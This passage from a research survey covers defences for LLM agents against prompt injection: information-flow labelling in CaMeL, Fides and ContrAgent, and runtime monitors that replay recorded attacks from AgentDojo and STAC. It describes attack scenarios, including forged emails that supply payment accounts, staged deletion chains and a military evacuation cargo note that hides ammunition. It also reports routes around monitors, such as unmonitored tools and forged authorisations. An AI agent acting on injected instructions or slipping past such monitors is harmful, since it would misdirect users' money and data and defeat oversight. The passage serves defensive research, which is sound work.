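Rules about the order of calls may not stop an agent from acting on a planted instruction. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and a forged email supplies the account number, the sequence of calls can look normal. Information-flow methods therefore track where data come from. An integrity label records whether data come from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may see them. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data gets the strictest of their labels. A policy can then require that the account number in a transfer come from a trusted source, or that a confidential file go only to people who may read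 it.

This quickly becomes restrictive when applied to a language model. Once the model has read an untrusted email, the email might influence everything it writes, so all its later calls become untrusted too. CaMeL and Fides, two 2025 systems that Xiao and colleagues cite as examples of this approach, deal with the problem in different ways.

In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, a language model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts values such as dates and names from emails and web pages. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels attached to values and checks them before each tool call. An email can therefore supply a false value but can't add a step to the program.

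Fides, by Manuel Costa and colleagues, lets the agent plan as it goes. It stores untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading their contents. This keeps the planner's label trusted for longer. If the planner reads the contents, its label becomes untrusted, and the system blocks any later action that requires trusted input.

Both systems enforce their policies regardless of how the model behaves, so they don't need to detect attacks. The guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. It doesn't ensure that a document's contents are true, so an agent may still give the user a faithful summary of a misleading web page.

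CaMeL also makes some legitimate tasks impossible. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Like a conditional plan, CaMeL's program can branch on what the agent learns, but only in ways that the planner anticipated. It can't handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text.

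ContrAgent uses a simpler check that treats a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool result but not in the user's message. The check blocks calls that would send something to an untrusted target unless that target is legitimate for the task. Xiao and colleagues applied it to recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the task completion rate fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A classifier that looks for injected text reduced the attack success rate to 8%, but it also reduced the task completion rate to 41.9%.

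ContrAgent had an advantage here that it wouldn't have in practice, because the researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own solutions. The check also compares only the values themselves, so it can lose track of information that the model has rewritten. The paper reports an even lower figure, 0.8% successful attacks, for contracts that the researchers derived from the same attacks they tested them on, so this figure doesn't show how the system would handle new attacks.

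### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues (2026) asked how well general rules work when their designer has not tailored them to a benchmark. They took runs that other researchers had already recorded and fed them to MonPoly, the monitoring tool for first-order rules with time limits. Most of the runs came from two collections:

- AgentDojo, from which they used 6,680 runs of GPT-4o under attack and 123 harmless ones. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of these runs.
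- STAC, which contains 483 attack chains. Each call in a chain looks harmless until the last one does the damage.

The monitor checked five rules, each requiring an approval before a certain type of action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or a setting. A program assigned each tool to a type by looking for keywords in the tool's name. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, gets confirmation for the deletion and deletes the entry. The monitor raises no alert because the confirmation comes before the deletion.

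| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains. A programming error in MonPoly is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but this agreement doesn't fix any weaknesses in the rules.

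The rules flagged 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks before the final harmful call, usually one call ahead, which would leave time to intervene. They flagged another 17.7% at that call. But they also raised many false alarms. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of the alarms would be for attacks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but are unsuitable for blocking calls automatically.

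The keywords caused some errors. The monitor originally treated "ack" in a tool's name as short for "acknowledge", and so as a sign of approval. But "ack" also occurs in "Slack", a messaging service, so the monitor counted 595 calls to Slack tools as approvals and missed attacks that followed them. Even after corrections, the results depend on how tools are classified. With other reasonable classifications, the rules flagged 69% to 80% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 26% to 44% of the harmless runs.

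The same five rules did much worse on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, flagging 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm is in the text, such as bad advice or leaked private information, so there is no suspicious sequence of actions to find. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records and that 97% of its alarms were correct. But they built ContrAgent's contracts from the benchmark's own list of risks, and it can also search text for patterns.

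### Why the rules flagged harmless runs

Kekatos and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to gaps in the recordings. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the rule "no transfer without earlier approval" flags every transfer, and a simple list of risky tools would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where harmless runs also often involve payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

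Better recording would not solve this for AgentDojo, because the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. Users do speak again in STAC, but they give approval before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. The researchers also examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policy tells the agent to ask before it changes anything, and found that the user explicitly agreed before the change in 52.5% of them. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a monitor would detect. A suitable benchmark would need both τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks.

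None of the three attack collections contains timestamps either, so the researchers could not use them to test rules such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old". They wrote their own short logs to show that MonPoly evaluates these rules correctly. In one, the monitor allows an export 12 hours after the user's consent but reports a violation when the same export comes after 48 hours. These tests show that the logic can express time limits, but not how often violations occur in practice.

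### Rules about particular payees

The recordings do contain some useful information, such as the names of payees and recipients. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and makes a transfer. In one, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule about types of action cannot tell these runs apart, but a rule about the payee can:

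`G ∀p (transfer(p) → once known(p))`

Here `known(p)` is true when payee `p` appears in the account data. Kekatos and colleagues tested this rule and a similar one for email recipients.

| Tasks | What the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Every unapproved financial action | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Banking | Transfers to unknown payees | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
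| Office work | All unapproved sending of data | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Office work | Emails to unknown recipients | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

These samples are small, so the researchers also looked at harmless runs of many other models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 in 1,376 office runs. Neither could add any, because each specific rule flags only runs that the general one also flags. When the researchers combined both specific rules with the remaining general ones on all types of task, the share of harmless runs with an alarm fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because the other rules still flagged many of them.

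A new payee can also be legitimate, such as a tenant's new landlord. Kekatos and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm each new payee, which again works only if the user can answer during the conversation.

The payee rule is only as reliable as its records, and an attacker may be able to write to them. The researchers also tested their stricter rule for this reason. It ties each known payee to a lookup that the agent itself made, just as histories in the situation calculus tie every sensing result to a sensing action.

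The stricter rule withstood every manipulation of this kind that the researchers tried. Both rules flagged exactly the same attacks and harmless runs in the original recordings, so a test without an active attacker would not have revealed the difference. The stricter rule offers no protection if the attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

### What a trace must contain

Ferrando gives a general condition for a sufficient view of the events. For the rules in their study, Kekatos and colleagues list twelve fields that a system should record for every event.

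| Fields | What they make possible |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Time limits, such as an approval that expires after 24 hours |
| Actor, tool, action | Rules about who does what |
| Object, recipient | Rules about a particular order, file or payee |
| Source, trust domain | Checking whether a value comes from a trusted system |
| Approval number | Linking an approval to the exact action it covers |
| Session number | Checking whether a contact existed before this session |
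| State before, state after | Rules about what the action changed |

The software that runs the tools has all this information when it makes the call, so recording it takes little extra work. Current benchmarks mostly provide the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. A field is also useless if nothing ever fills it. In AgentDojo, for example, an approval number would always be blank.

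### How agents respond when a monitor blocks them

A replay can show that a rule would have flagged a call, but not what the agent would have done next. It might have found a legitimate way to finish, given up, or tried to reach the same result with a different tool. Kekatos and colleagues did not run any live agents, so they could not measure how many tasks agents would have failed because of their rules. In live tests of ContrAgent, success on the healthcare tasks fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the message about a blocked call, although it was free to do so.

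In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) put a monitor into a simulation where the planner has to react to the monitor's decisions. One of the simulated agents organises medical evacuations. An aircraft with protective medical markings may cross the front line, but not if it carries ammunition. In one attack, the agent requests the markings, plans a route across the line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft. Each step is acceptable alone, and the ammunition appears only in a free-text note. To stop the last step, the monitor has to combine the aircraft's position, the earlier grant of the markings and the content of the note.

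The system therefore has separate monitors for place, time and text, and combines their verdicts. It tests each call on a copy of the simulated world and executes it only if the combined verdict allows it. In each of two military settings, all nine attacks succeeded without the monitors and none succeeded with all three, and the system refused none of the nine harmless runs. With only one or two of the monitors, a substantial share of the attacks still succeeded. The text monitor was a list of keywords, so a differently worded note might get past it.

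In another experiment, a planner that didn't know the rules broke them in most missions when unmonitored and in none when monitored. After the monitors refused an action, the planner still found a permitted way to complete about four missions in five. A real system could not always use this design, because there is usually no copy of the world in which to test a payment or an email first.

The researchers also looked for ways around the monitors and found two. Three tools could move patient records without passing through the check on where records may go, and a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that required a real one. The rules were correct in both cases, but the monitor didn't cover the calls in the first case and accepted evidence it should have rejected in the second.
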